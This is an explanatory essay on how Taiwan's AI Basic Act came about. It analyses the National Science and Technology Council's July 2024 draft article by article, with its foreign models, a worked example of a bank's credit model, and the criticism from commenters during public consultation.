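# Origins of Taiwan's AI Basic Act and the National Science and Technology Council's July 2024 draft

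## What is a basic act, and why did Taiwan choose one for AI?

On 15 July 2024 Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level science agency, published an 18-article draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act (人工智慧基本法草案) and opened it to public comment for 60 days. The draft set principles and tasks for government and imposed no direct duties or penalties on companies. The legislature passed an altered, 20-article version on 23 December 2025, and the president promulgated it on 14 January 2026.

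In Taiwan, a ministry or council usually drafts a government bill, publishes it for comment and then sends it to the Executive Yuan, the cabinet. Ministers there review the text and send a bill to the Legislative Yuan, the parliament, where committees examine it before the full chamber votes. Legislators can also file their own bills, and they filed many on AI. The following dates for the government's text come from *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*, by the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin 章 (2026). The NSTC sent its draft to the Executive Yuan on 22 October 2024. On 26 February 2025, the Executive Yuan transferred responsibility for the draft to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), whose remit covers AI risk management and data governance. The Executive Yuan sent the revised text, the Cabinet bill, to the Legislative Yuan on 28 August 2025.

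### How a basic act works

A basic act (基本法, translated as "fundamental act" in some official English texts) is a statute that sets principles and government tasks for a policy field and leaves the binding detail to other laws. The Educational Fundamental Act of 1999 sets out the aims of education and obliges the state to protect students' rights, while separate statutes govern schools, teachers and degrees. The Communications Basic Act of 2004 committed the government to creating an independent regulator, the National Communications Commission, and to making the older telecom and broadcasting laws consistent with the act. The Indigenous Peoples Basic Law of 2005 gave the authorities three years to revise other laws to match its principles.

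Article 21 of that last statute requires private parties, as well as the government, to consult indigenous communities and obtain their consent before developing their land. So a Taiwanese basic act can bind private parties if the legislature wants it to.

A basic act has the same rank as an ordinary statute. When two statutes conflict under Taiwanese law, the more specific one prevails, and Chang 章 finds no exemption for basic acts. He gives the example of university theses. A student can object to publication under the Copyright Act, but the National Central Library may still make the thesis available to readers on its premises because the Degree Conferral Act deals specifically with theses. In most such conflicts, a basic act on AI would be the more general law, so the other statute would prevail. Its effect therefore depends on what ministries and the legislature do afterwards.

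In rough outline, MODA promotes a risk classification framework, a common scheme for sorting AI uses by risk. The regulators for finance, health and other sectors then write risk-based rules for their own industries and help those industries write codes of conduct. All agencies have two years to find and fix laws that do not fit the Act, and until they do, they interpret gaps in line with it. The Act also lists harmful uses that the government must restrict or prohibit "according to law", which means under some other law. The official text, the Presidential Office's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), leaves everything it does not cover to other statutes. A bank or a hospital would encounter the policy only as a rule from its usual regulator.

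MODA issued its framework on 7 July 2026. According to CNA's *數發部公告AI風險分類框架 助各部會識別評估與應對* (2026), it has 20 subclasses under three classes: flaws in a system's technical design, problems in operation and human use after deployment, and effects on society and the environment. These classes sort risks by kind but do not yet rate how serious a given use is, and the rules come later. Two months after the framework came out, an NSTC deputy minister gave two years as the time for building risk management and data governance, Hsieh 謝 (2026) reported in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*.

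The EU AI Act, by contrast, is comprehensive regulation, a single law that imposes duties and penalties on AI developers and users across industries. *淺談當前人工智慧發展的若干重要法律議題及法制展望*, a June 2024 survey by Hsiung 熊, a partner at the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li, describes the Act's four risk tiers. The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management system, govern their training data, keep records and prepare technical documents that prove compliance. Limited-risk systems carry lighter duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and minimal-risk systems carry almost none. Fines for the banned uses go up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

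Lawyers often describe this difference as one between hard law and soft law. In *歐盟《人工智慧法》之制度設計、規範內涵與治理侷限*, Lin Ching-Fu 林 (2025) defines hard law as binding legislation and soft law as non-binding guidelines and principles that rely on the market and self-regulation. He concedes that the split is too simple. Chang 章 places Taiwan's Act on the soft-law side, with the approaches of the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, because the Act addresses only government and has no penalties of its own.

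The label fits a bit awkwardly, because a statutory deadline binds ministries in a way that a guideline does not. But the three-year deadline in the Indigenous Peoples Basic Law expired in 2008, and the legislature had still not passed the autonomy and land statutes that the law called for when the NSTC published its AI draft.

### Guidelines and bills before July 2024

The executive branch started with guidelines that had no legal force. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology, the NSTC's predecessor, issued AI research guidelines based on three values: human-centredness, sustainable development, and diversity and inclusion. The ministry used these values to derive eight principles for researchers, including fairness, safety, privacy, explainability and accountability.

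Legislators were already asking for a statute. In May 2019 Hsu Yu-jen (許毓仁) and 20 colleagues filed an AI Development Basic Act, which Chang 章 counts as the first legislative proposal on AI in Taiwan. Another bill of that name followed in 2020, and the Taiwan People's Party (TPP), a small opposition party, filed an AI Development Act in September 2022. These bills made little progress. As of 2023, according to the legal guide from Chambers, the legislature had not reviewed the draft AI development basic act then before it. Unfinished bills in Taiwan lapse when a legislature's term ends, so sponsors had to start again in 2020 and in 2024. The title of the education committee's December 2022 hearing listed AI alongside virtual currency, the metaverse and anti-fraud education in schools.

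The most detailed early text came from outside government. In September 2023 the *Taiwan Law Review* (月旦法學雜誌) printed a 24-article draft as an appendix to an article by Chang Li-ching (張麗卿) and others. *人工智慧基本法草案總說明及草案條文* (張 and colleagues, 2023) reads like a finished government bill, and its preamble even refers to the Executive Yuan as "this Yuan". Much of the draft is standard for a basic act, including budgets, tax breaks, principles and a deadline for reviewing other laws (three years here, with a clause borrowed from the Ocean Basic Act).

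Articles 17 to 19 would have placed real obligations on companies, even though the text called itself a basic act. Before putting an AI product on the market, a developer or provider would have to file technical documents with the regulator and publish them. If an assessment found risk, the company would also have to file a safety monitoring plan, and for a high-risk system it would need the regulator's approval before going ahead. After launch, it would have to file regular safety reports. Anyone whose system seriously harmed people's lives, health, freedom or property would have to notify the regulator at once, a duty that the drafters modelled on food safety law. The articles contain no fines, so they are still much less strict than the EU's rules.

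This text, or one very close to it, seems to have reached the legislature the next spring. In March 2024, less than a week after the European Parliament approved the EU AI Act, Wu Tsung-hsien (吳宗憲) of the opposition Kuomintang (KMT) presented a basic act bill. According to the Taipei Times (2024), he presented it with the International Artificial Intelligence and Law Research Foundation, which had presented its own draft in 2023. *Taiwan's AI Basic Act set for 2025*, a November 2024 DIGITIMES overview of the competing texts, describes Wu's bill as making MODA the central authority, providing for safety monitoring and reports of serious incidents, and citing Article 3 of the Basic Environmental Act. The *Taiwan Law Review* draft has all of these features.

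The TPP had meanwhile filed a second bill in December 2023, with "management" added to the title. Wu's bill was not a basic act with only high-level principles, and neither was another KMT bill that would have required companies to minimise the personal data they handle and let people see and control it. PPC Land's trade-press summary, *Taiwan drafts AI Basic Act amid chip dominance and regulatory gaps*, is therefore too sweeping when it describes every AI bill since 2019 that way.

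### The draft that did not appear in 2023

The NSTC's July 2024 draft was almost a year late. On 4 July 2023, Vice Premier Cheng Wen-tsan said the government expected to have a basic law ready for the legislature in September. The NSTC added that the law would define AI, promote an AI industry, and cover privacy, data governance, risk controls and ethics (Taipei Times, 2023).

Two weeks later, reports conflicted on whether the plan was going ahead. On 18 July the NSTC minister, Wu Tsung-tsong (吳政忠), presented draft guidance on generative AI for civil servants. Officials could not use such tools for classified documents or enter personal data into them, and they had to make the final judgement themselves. Wu said at the same event that work on a basic law was under way, according to *NSTC releases draft AI rules for government staff* (Pan, 2023). But according to the headline of a DIGITIMES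 report on his remarks that day, *NSTC to hold off on basic AI law proposal*, the council was holding back over concerns that a law might hinder innovation.

Both accounts can be true if staff kept drafting while the minister put off the proposal. The Executive Yuan issued the guidance in August, but no bill followed in September. Chuang and Ke report in *Has Taiwan's AI Basic Act stalled again?* that the NSTC announced plans in November to introduce one. In May 2024 a new minister, Wu Cheng-wen (吳誠文), told legislators that he hoped to have the text by the end of October.

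The only recorded reason for the delay is fear of hindering innovation, and the only evidence for it is a headline. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' later *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading* does not explain the delay. It says planning began in 2024 and omits the 2023 promise.

### What officials said about the form

The NSTC gave its reasons when it published the draft, and BlockTempo, a trade news site, reported them the next day. The council argued that AI affects the public in fields from medicine and finance to transport and farming, and brings new risks as well as benefits. It said major countries were therefore looking for governance principles, and gave two examples: the EU AI Act, which stresses people's rights, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which assigned AI tasks to federal departments. The council also wanted government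 to more actively encourage research, build infrastructure and support industry.

Others described the bill's aims similarly that summer. Premier Cho Jung-tai told the legislature in June that the bill would centre on human autonomy, including privacy and freedom from discrimination, and spoke of "democratic" AI innovation. Wu Cheng-wen promised to balance industry, innovation and human rights. In *NSTC announced the draft Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, the lawyers Tseng and Huang wrote that the bill was meant to create a legal environment that helps AI develop while taking human rights and risks into account.

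These are reasons for having a law on AI. None of the statements includes a reason for preferring a basic act to comprehensive regulation, or any mention of the government weighing the two. Wu Tsung-tsong's worry about innovation comes closest, but he was talking about whether to propose a basic law at all. The reasons for choosing a basic act have to be inferred from the government's actions and legal scholars' interpretations of them.

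### How well the likely reasons hold up

Industrial promotion has the most evidence behind it. It was on the NSTC's list in July 2023 and in its explanation a year later. MODA's own web page on the law, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*, pairs principles for government with incentives for industry. The priority has lasted, too. In September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of the most advanced models, the Executive Yuan's spokesperson answered with Taiwan's place in the AI supply chain and the premier's slogan that computing power is national power, as Hsieh 謝 reported. Lin 林 is blunter and argues that Taiwan's AI governance favours industrial innovation and neglects the need for regulation. (The journal accepted his article in August 2024, so this is a verdict on years of policy more than on the draft.)

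Still, a government can promote an industry and regulate it in the same statute. South Korea's December 2024 law, also called a basic act, supports AI companies and allows the government to fine them. The *Taiwan Law Review* draft likewise combined subsidies and tax breaks with pre-market filings. Officials' aim of promoting the industry explains why they were wary of imposing duties on companies, but they could still have included some.

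Another consideration was compatibility with foreign rules, which were diverging. The EU published its AI Act on 12 July 2024, three days before the NSTC released its draft, which cited both that act and an American order. Copying either model then would have committed Taiwan to one side, and President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. A law of principles avoids that problem. The NSTC did value alignment. DIGITIMES reported that by November the council was waiting for international standards so that Taiwan's framework would match them, but the council gave this as the reason for a delay, after it had settled on the form of the law. Taiwanese companies that sell AI systems in Europe must also obey the EU Act regardless of Taiwanese law, so similar rules at home would add less to their costs.

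The speed of the technology is a reason to keep details out of the statute. Officials cited it for the 2023 guidance on generative AI, when the NSTC said it would watch new applications and adjust the rules. The EU's experience gives this argument some support. The European Commission proposed its tiers in 2021, and legislators had to rework the text heavily after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, as Lin 林 recounts. But a legislature can still write a short duty to report serious accidents and leave the definitions to ministries. The *Taiwan Law Review* draft did much the same with risk levels, which it left for government to set. The basic act has not been fast either. It was promised for September 2023 and took effect in January 2026, and its deadline for revising other rules falls in January 2028.

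Existing sector laws were the weakest of the four reasons for choosing a basic act, at least as those laws stood in 2024. A basic act that leaves the work to sector regulators makes sense if those regulators have, or will soon write, enforceable rules. Hsiung 熊 reviewed the rules that existed. A 2018 statute let companies test self-driving vehicles under relaxed rules, and nearly 20 trials had been approved. The financial regulator had published six principles for AI in finance in October 2023 and a draft guideline that December, but the guideline was only advisory. The rules for automated investment advisers came from a trade association. General laws on privacy, copyright and consumer protection also applied to AI.

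Existing laws applied unevenly to AI. If a self-driving car injures someone, the Civil Code makes the driver liable, but it is hard to call someone a driver if they weren't driving. The victim might have to sue the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act and argue about what level of safety the technology allowed at the time. Hsiung saw no formal plan to review such gaps. A month before the draft appeared, he also asked whether a basic act would deal with questions like liability or only declare principles.

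### The argument over comprehensive regulation

The case for a single binding law rests largely on gaps like these, and Lin 林 gives two foreign examples. In the Netherlands, Uber and Ola drivers went to court after automated systems cut off their work. The court upheld their right to information about how the systems worked, but EU data protection law only let them ask for an explanation, not challenge whether a company should automate such decisions at all. In the United States, the Justice Department sued Meta because its advertising algorithm chose who saw housing adverts partly by race, religion and sex. Meta settled in 2022, paid a penalty and gave up the tool. Lin treats the case as a warning even though the government won, because without a dedicated framework and a responsible agency, each authority investigates what happens to reach it and much goes uninvestigated.

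On data law, the Dutch case seems more instructive for Taiwan, whose officials had put privacy near the centre of their plans.

A law about personal data covers only part of the problem, and Lin argues that Taiwan's focus on personal data cannot replace AI legislation. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal reform group, made the related point in its comments on the draft that rights protect people only when the law recognises them and someone is accountable for enforcing them.

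The two camps disagreed about whether companies should have any obligations under the ethical principles in their drafts, but hardly about the values themselves. Wang, in *Legislation of Ethical Norms for Artificial Intelligence*, compared the principles in the NSTC's draft with those in the foundation's and found that both stay close to the principles of other major countries.

Scholars who want firmer rules do not necessarily want the EU's. Lin 林 says he is not urging Taiwan to adopt the EU AI Act or its model wholesale. He criticises its risk tiers as limited and its transparency rules as too weak, and he expects its regulatory sandboxes (supervised test schemes for new products) to fragment regulation. The American government, by contrast, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that heavy European regulation would hold back innovation.

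Lin criticizes Taiwan for lacking both an overall regulatory strategy and legislation for particular sectors. A basic act can supply at most the overall strategy. In July 2024 sectors were governed mainly by AI guidelines, and the NSTC's draft relied on sector regulators to turn these into stronger rules.

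## What did the July 2024 draft say, and where did its clauses come from?

The NSTC drew up the text after long discussions with industry leaders, university deans and officials, according to Shan in *NSTC proposes draft act to manage AI development*. That account does not mention civil society groups, several of which sent critical comments once the text was public. The council had planned to publish the draft in August, BlockTempo reported, but released it on 15 July. Comments closed on 13 September. The NSTC then planned to review the text again and send it to the cabinet by the end of October, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan rolls out draft artificial intelligence law* (2024).

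Taiwanese ministries usually print a draft bill with an explanation beside each article. The NSTC used these explanations, which have no legal force, to name the foreign and domestic texts behind its clauses. Many of the explanations exist in English because the Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a regional trade association for banks and asset managers, copied them into its comments (ASIFMA, 2024).

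In the table in ASIFMA's English version, the explanations of the draft's principles are one row too low, so a note on human autonomy appears beside the clause on privacy. The summary by the law firm K&L Gates, *Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council Has Published the Draft Bill* (2024), pairs them correctly.

### The definition and the seven principles

Article 1 set out the law's purposes, which included protecting people's lives, health, safety and rights. Article 2 defined AI, the only term the draft defined, as a "machine-based system" that can operate autonomously. Such a system takes input or senses its surroundings and uses machine learning and algorithms to pursue explicit or implicit objectives. Its outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, affect a physical or virtual environment.

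The NSTC cited four models for the definition in Article 2: the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the EU AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. The wording is also very close to the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The NSTC did not list the OECD as a source for Article 2, but the EU uses much the same definition, so the phrasing could have come through the EU.

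The only substantive difference is that the NSTC wrote "machine learning and algorithms" where the OECD's definition has a system that "infers" from its input how to generate output. Read literally, the NSTC's wording excludes older expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded by hand and which the EU counts as AI. This choice remains in the Act's official text, which drops "machine-based" but otherwise keeps the draft's definition almost word for word.

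Article 3 listed seven principles that the government had to follow when promoting AI research and use.

| Principle | Main content | Model that the NSTC cited |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development and well-being | Consider social fairness and the environment; offer education and training to narrow the digital divide | Hiroshima Process code of conduct |
| Human autonomy | Support autonomy; respect basic rights and cultural values; allow human oversight | OECD Recommendation on AI |
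| Privacy and data governance | Protect personal data and collect as little as necessary; open up non-sensitive data for reuse | US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| Security and safety | Protect systems against threats and attacks during development and use | US Blueprint; Singapore's proposed framework for generative AI |
| Transparency and explainability | Disclose or label AI output appropriately, so that people can assess its risks and its effect on their rights | EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI |
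| Fairness and non-discrimination | Avoid algorithmic bias as far as possible; prevent discriminatory results for particular groups | US Blueprint |
| Accountability | Take on internal governance duties and external social responsibilities | Singapore's proposed framework |

All five documents in the right-hand column are voluntary. The G7 countries wrote the Hiroshima code for companies that build advanced AI, and the White House published the Blueprint in October 2022 as guidance. An expert group wrote the EU's guidelines in 2019, five years before the EU had a binding law. The NSTC used that law elsewhere in the draft, but not for the principles.

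K&L Gates gives a foreign source for every principle, although Taiwan's 2019 research guidelines already contained several of them. Citing foreign texts made it easier to present the draft as consistent with other countries' approaches.

The transparency principle covers less than its title suggests. People can learn from a disclosure or label that a machine produced something, but not why the machine reached a particular result, which is what explainability usually means. The NSTC's note mentioned balancing accuracy against explainability, but the clause itself contained nothing about explaining a decision to the person it affects.

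### Promotion, test schemes and existing laws

Article 4 made the government responsible for promoting AI research, applications and infrastructure. It had to plan how to allocate resources and could offer subsidies, investment, tax breaks and help with financing. Under Article 7, it was to work with private companies and join international research programmes. Article 8 covered AI education in schools, industry, government and the wider public.

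Under Article 6, sector regulators "may" set up regulatory sandboxes for new AI products and services, or improve existing ones, but they were not required to. The NSTC modeled the article on the EU AI Act. In its explanation, it described EU governments as encouraged to create sandboxes so that developers could test products for a limited time before release. The EU Act actually requires every member state to have at least one.

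Under Article 5, officials had to interpret every other law that touches AI consistently with the seven principles, and in a way that did not hinder new technology and services. The NSTC cited Article 6 of the Communications Basic Act, a similar rule that telecom and broadcasting regulators had worked with since 2004. It also cited a South Korean framework law on the use of information technology and a 2023 Australian government discussion paper on safe and responsible AI.

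The two instructions in Article 5 can conflict, for example when an official reads a data rule strictly because of the privacy principle and the strict reading delays a new service. K&L Gates summarises the clause as protecting new technology "within the core principles", which would put the principles first. Tseng and Huang list the two requirements side by side with no order of priority, and ASIFMA's translation reads the same way. On that wording, an official could have defended either a strict or a lenient reading of the data rule, which helps to explain why the Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* singled out this article.

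### Harm, risk and accountability

Four articles, 9 to 12, covered the dangers of AI.

Article 9 required the government to prevent AI from harming people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, the social order or the environment. It also had to prevent AI from breaking existing laws through conflicts of interest, bias, discrimination, false advertising, or misleading or falsified information. The NSTC took this approach from President Biden's 2023 executive order. In its explanation, the NSTC named the Taiwanese laws it meant, including those on child welfare, fair trade, consumer protection and personal data. For the second group of harms, Article 9 mostly covered conduct that was already illegal, and it did not add any offences.

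The same article allowed MODA and other agencies to provide or recommend tools for assessing AI systems. MODA's digital industry agency already had a draft guide in March 2024, *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)*, with basic requirements for AI products, suggested measures, a testing procedure and test items.

Article 10 contained the risk classification framework. MODA was to consult international standards and promote a framework compatible with those abroad. Each sector regulator could then write risk classification standards for its own industry. The verb was again "may", as the Judicial Reform Foundation pointed out, so a regulator could decline to write any. (Under the final Act, sector regulators have to follow MODA's framework when they write their risk rules.)

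The NSTC's explanation of Article 10 gave the EU's four risk levels, including banned practices, as an example MODA might consult, but Shan reported that MODA's framework would resemble NIST's. The EU is the better supported model for this article, because ASIFMA's table lists the NIST framework under Article 12. The NIST framework would also have been an odd model for a classification scheme, since it has no tiers and mainly describes how an organisation can find, measure and manage its own risks. The draft itself had no risk levels, no list of high-risk uses and no bans.

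Article 11 required the government to use standards, specifications or guidelines to identify, assess and reduce the risks of using AI. The government also had to look for weaknesses and possible abuse according to the risk classification. These measures were meant to make AI decisions easier to verify and keep them under human control. This article, too, was modeled on the Biden order.

Article 12 came closest to regulation. The government was to use the risk classification to make AI applications more trustworthy, through tools such as standards, testing, labelling, disclosure and traceability. It also had to set rules on the conditions for using AI, on who is responsible when something goes wrong, and on remedies, compensation and insurance. The draft did not contain these rules or name an agency for any of this work.

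English-language accounts of Article 12 differ on what it means. Focus Taiwan reported that the law would lead to rules on how the insurance industry can use AI, but ASIFMA's translation and Tseng and Huang's summary both list insurance with remedies and compensation, as a way to pay for harm. The accounts also differ on who would set up responsibility mechanisms, including rules for foreign AI products. In ASIFMA's version of the NSTC's explanation, "all organizations" would do so, which sounds like a duty on companies. In TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024), it is "all relevant authorities or agencies", and Shan also writes of government agencies, which might ask foreign AI operators to open an office in Taiwan. Reading this as a task for government fits the rest of the draft much better.

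The second paragraph of Article 12 exempted research, development and any other activity before "application" from the accountability rules in the first paragraph. The NSTC wanted to protect academic freedom and early-stage work in industry, and it cited Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act. That article exempts research, testing and development from the whole Act until a product reaches the market or enters service, but it does not exempt tests in real-world conditions. The NSTC exempted developers only from the accountability rules that would follow from Article 12, so other laws, such as privacy law, still applied. Shan's statement that AI "would not be subject to the regulations" during development is a little too broad for this reason. Unlike the EU, the NSTC did not exclude real-world tests from its exemption, and it did not define "application".

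The NSTC cited the EU AI Act more widely than any other foreign law, for the definition of AI, sandboxes, risk levels and the research exemption. The draft has no counterpart to the EU's obligations for providers of high-risk systems, which make up much of the Act. In form, the draft was closer to Biden's order, because both list tasks for government.

### Workers, data and the government's own use of AI

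Article 13 required the government to prevent skill gaps, protect labour rights and help people who lost their jobs to AI find work suited to their abilities. Article 14 required the data protection authority, a commission that Taiwan had not yet set up, to help sector regulators promote "data protection by default and by design". This means building privacy into an AI system from the start, for example by not collecting personal data that the system doesn't need. Tseng and Huang mention MODA's guidelines on privacy-enhancing technologies as an example.

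Article 15 had two aims that are somewhat in tension. The government was to set up ways to open, share and reuse data so that AI developers had more of it, and to review the relevant laws regularly. It also had to improve the quality and quantity of that data while ensuring that the results of training upheld Taiwan's multicultural values and respected intellectual property. A developer short of Taiwanese text would want as much of it as possible, including copyrighted books and news articles, but the article did not specify whether the developer could use them without permission.

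Apart from Article 16, the draft placed few duties on anyone who uses AI. That article would have required the government to assess the risks when it used AI in its own work or services, and to plan how to respond to them. Government agencies and public institutions would also have had to write rules of use or set up internal controls. The article would have turned part of the 2023 guidance on generative AI for civil servants into a statutory duty and extended it to AI in general.

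Article 17 required the government to review its responsibilities and regulations and bring them into line with the act. Until then, sector regulators were to work with the NSTC wherever existing rules had a gap, and interpret and apply the law in keeping with the act. K&L Gates found it unclear whether the review would lead to a new AI regulator or give the role to an existing agency.

The NSTC modeled this article on Taiwan's basic acts on education, communications, indigenous peoples and the ocean. The Judicial Reform Foundation noted that the last three set deadlines of two or three years. The NSTC borrowed the review clause but left out the deadline, and it gave no reason in the explanation that ASIFMA translated. The long delay under the indigenous peoples law might have made officials cautious, but critics can at least cite a deadline that the government has missed. The draft also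 set no start date, leaving the Executive Yuan to decide when the law would take effect.

### What the draft would have meant for a bank

Suppose the legislature had passed the July 2024 draft unchanged, no agency had yet written rules under it, and a private bank in Taipei wanted a model that predicts which loan applicants will default.

The bank first collects past customers' records and trains the model on them. The Personal Data Protection Act already covers this, regardless of the draft. Hsiung 熊 explains that the Act lists a person's financial situation as personal data, so the bank must follow the Act when it collects, processes or uses the records or sends them abroad. If the bank added medical or criminal records, the stricter rules for sensitive data would apply.

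At this stage, the draft gives the bank more benefits than obligations. The bank might qualify for a subsidy or tax break under Article 4. If the Financial Supervisory Commission (FSC), Taiwan's financial regulator, chose to run a suitable sandbox under Article 6, the bank could apply to test the model there. Article 12 exempts development work from future accountability rules.

The bank has at most an unenforceable duty to avoid bias and collect as little data as possible. The exemption's wording says that development must still comply with the seven principles, and K&L Gates reads it that way too. But Article 3 requires only the government to follow the principles, no agency is responsible for checking whether a developer does, and there is no penalty.

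Next the bank tries the model on 500 real applicants, with a loan officer making the final decision. The bank would say it is still testing, but an applicant whom the officer turned down on the model's advice would probably say that "application" has begun. The EU's exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. Whether the NSTC's exemption covers this trial depends on a definition that still has to be written. This makes no practical difference for now, because there are no accountability rules to be exempt from.

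Then the bank puts the model into full use, and the model rejects a woman with a steady income. The draft's fairness principle covers bias in the model, its transparency principle covers disclosure of the model's output, Article 9 covers unlawful discrimination, and Article 12 covers responsibility and compensation. The draft gives these tasks to the government. The bank does not have to tell her that a model was involved, explain the result, test the model for bias or take out insurance, unless another law requires it. She can ask to see and correct her data under the Personal Data Protection Act. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use, which creates obligations for both the model's supplier and the bank.

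The FSC is the most likely source of new duties for the Taiwanese bank. The Banking Act lets it set binding rules for banks' internal controls, and it could use that power to require bias tests without a basic act. The legislature could also create new duties by amending the banking or data protection laws or passing a new law. MODA could not do so through its framework, which only gives regulators a common scheme.

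Article 10 would have been a weaker basis for such a rule. In Taiwan, new duties for private parties need a statute, or a regulation that a statute specifically authorises. The article authorised the FSC to write risk classification standards. The NSTC's explanation also mentioned "related management regulations", but that explanation was not part of the law. If the FSC had classed credit scoring as high-risk under Article 10 alone, the bank would have had no new duties, because the draft attached no consequences to any risk class.

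Article 17 offered a slower route. The FSC, working with the NSTC, could interpret existing rules in line with the principles, so a rule on treating customers fairly might come to cover a biased model. The bank's obligation would then come from the existing rule. But the bank's lawyers could cite Article 5 to argue that such a strict interpretation would hinder a new service.

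## What did commenters want changed?

The NSTC's foresight division took comments by email from 15 July to 13 September 2024, the dates given in Digital Policy Alert's *National Science and Technology Council opened consultation on basic law*. At least two organisations wrote on the last day. Information about the responses comes from groups that published their own, mostly human rights groups and trade bodies for banks and technology companies, rather than from an official count or summary. It shows what those groups wanted, but not how many people agreed with them or how the NSTC weighed their comments.

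Several commenters also wanted more consultation. In its *Submission of initial inputs on preview of the draft* (2024), the international digital rights group Access Now asked for English summaries, further rounds of consultation and briefings for people abroad. ASIFMA suggested quarterly consultations after the law passed. In *Approaching Smarter AI Regulations* (2024), the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan called for public hearings before the draft went to the cabinet. By the time that article came out in November, the NSTC had already sent the draft to the cabinet, less than six weeks after comments closed.

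### Principles or enforceable rules

The Judicial Reform Foundation supported the decision to legislate but called the draft a hollow policy statement and compared it to a train that can accelerate but cannot slow down. It wanted rights people could assert in law, a named authority, deadlines for the follow-up rules and a list of banned uses.

The Judicial Reform Foundation based its argument about rights on Taiwan's other basic acts. The Educational Fundamental Act recognises students' right to learn and requires the government to provide a remedy when someone infringes it. The Indigenous Peoples Basic Law recognises rights to land and natural resources. For AI, the Foundation proposed a right to privacy that includes anonymity, and a right to autonomy that would let people withdraw from a system, request that it use as little of their data as possible, or choose a genuine alternative. The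 Foundation's *Digital Bill of Rights* (2024), which its digital law taskforce updated three days after the NSTC published the draft, contained a longer list of rights. The Foundation wanted the government to legislate for the whole digital environment, not only AI.

The Foundation overstated its case when it wrote that the draft did not mention people's rights or the government's obligation to protect them. Article 1 listed the protection of rights among the law's purposes, the principle on human autonomy required respect for basic rights, and Article 9 required the government to prevent harm. But the draft gave people no legal claim if an agency ignored these provisions, so the criticism is fair on enforcement. The Foundation's examples also show how little a declared right can achieve by itself, since the indigenous peoples law called for a land statute that still had not been enacted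 in 2024.

For a list of banned uses, the Foundation pointed to the EU AI Act, which it described as completely prohibiting practices including subliminal manipulation, social scoring, predictive policing of individuals and facial recognition. The EU's bans are narrower: police may use live facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and the ban on predicting crime covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Drafting a Taiwanese list would have meant debating the same exceptions. Access Now wanted to go further than the EU by banning all remote biometric identification, automated gender "detection" and behavioural prediction, because it thought no safeguard could make them compatible with human rights. Read literally, a ban on behavioural prediction would also cover a bank's model for predicting who will repay a loan.

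ASIFMA wanted regulators to rely on existing rules that apply whatever technology a company uses. If a new use of AI exposed a gap, it wanted them to first try to update those rules or issue guidance, and to write new standards only if that failed. Its members already had to follow general financial regulation and, in some countries, rules specific to AI, and ASIFMA warned that additional local AI standards would add a third layer.

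The July 2024 draft added no such layer, because it put no duties on companies. Its Article 17, which told the government to review existing laws, was quite close to the gap analysis that ASIFMA recommended. The two organisations disagreed about what should happen once the government found a gap. ASIFMA treated new rules as a last resort, while the Foundation wanted a deadline for them. ASIFMA's position best fits its own members, more than 160 firms including banks and asset managers. Supervisors already inspect these firms, whereas a start-up that sells software for screening CVs has no comparable supervisor.

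Technology companies seem to have been fairly content with the draft's form. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade body, largely supported it as flexible and in line with international frameworks, but asked that AI rules not override or conflict with sector regulations or trade obligations (CCIA, 2024).

Business and civil society groups both criticized the draft for not naming an authority to take charge of the law. The Foundation complained that readers had to piece together who was in charge from scattered clues. AmCham Taiwan wanted the NSTC to be the main coordinating body so that agencies would not interpret the law inconsistently. *Explaining Taiwan's AI Basic Act* (Bergström and Myslinski, 2024), published in AmCham's magazine, argued that the council's experience in research and innovation suited it to the role. That experience is also a reason for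 doubt, because an agency that promotes research would be coordinating the limits on it. Chang 章 attributes the omission to convention, since basic acts usually do not name an authority, but legislators later insisted on one.

Commenters objected much less to the principles themselves. Access Now supported writing all seven into law and asked how they would apply beyond government. Wang, a legal scholar, found the principles of the NSTC and of the International Artificial Intelligence and Law Research Foundation close to those of other countries, but disagreed with how both drafts turned them into legal text. He sees such principles as a guide for writing and applying other laws, which makes the drafting matter more than the choice of values. The published responses support his view, since none asked the NSTC to drop a principle and ASIFMA proposed changes to single words within the principles.

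### Who should rate the risks

The Foundation had two objections to Article 10, under which regulators "may" write risk standards based on MODA's framework. First, it thought "may" would also let a regulator write standards that departed from the framework, and it asked what practical use the article then had. The draft's wording supports this reading. The NSTC explained that industries differ, so each regulator should be able to set its own standards. This only partly answers the objection, because it justifies different standards for finance and health, but regulators could set different standards even if they were required to write them.

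The Foundation's second objection was that a basic act cannot authorise regulations, because that is the role of ordinary operational statutes. This objection is weaker, since Article 21 of the Indigenous Peoples Basic Law, one of the Foundation's own models, authorises regulations on how developers obtain a community's consent. The Foundation also pointed out, more convincingly, that the risk classes had no consequences.

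ASIFMA proposed that the NSTC publish a list of factors that make a use of AI high-risk and let each business rate its own uses, rather than have the government classify them. It argued that an official list of high-risk uses would become outdated because the technology changes, and the right precautions change with it.

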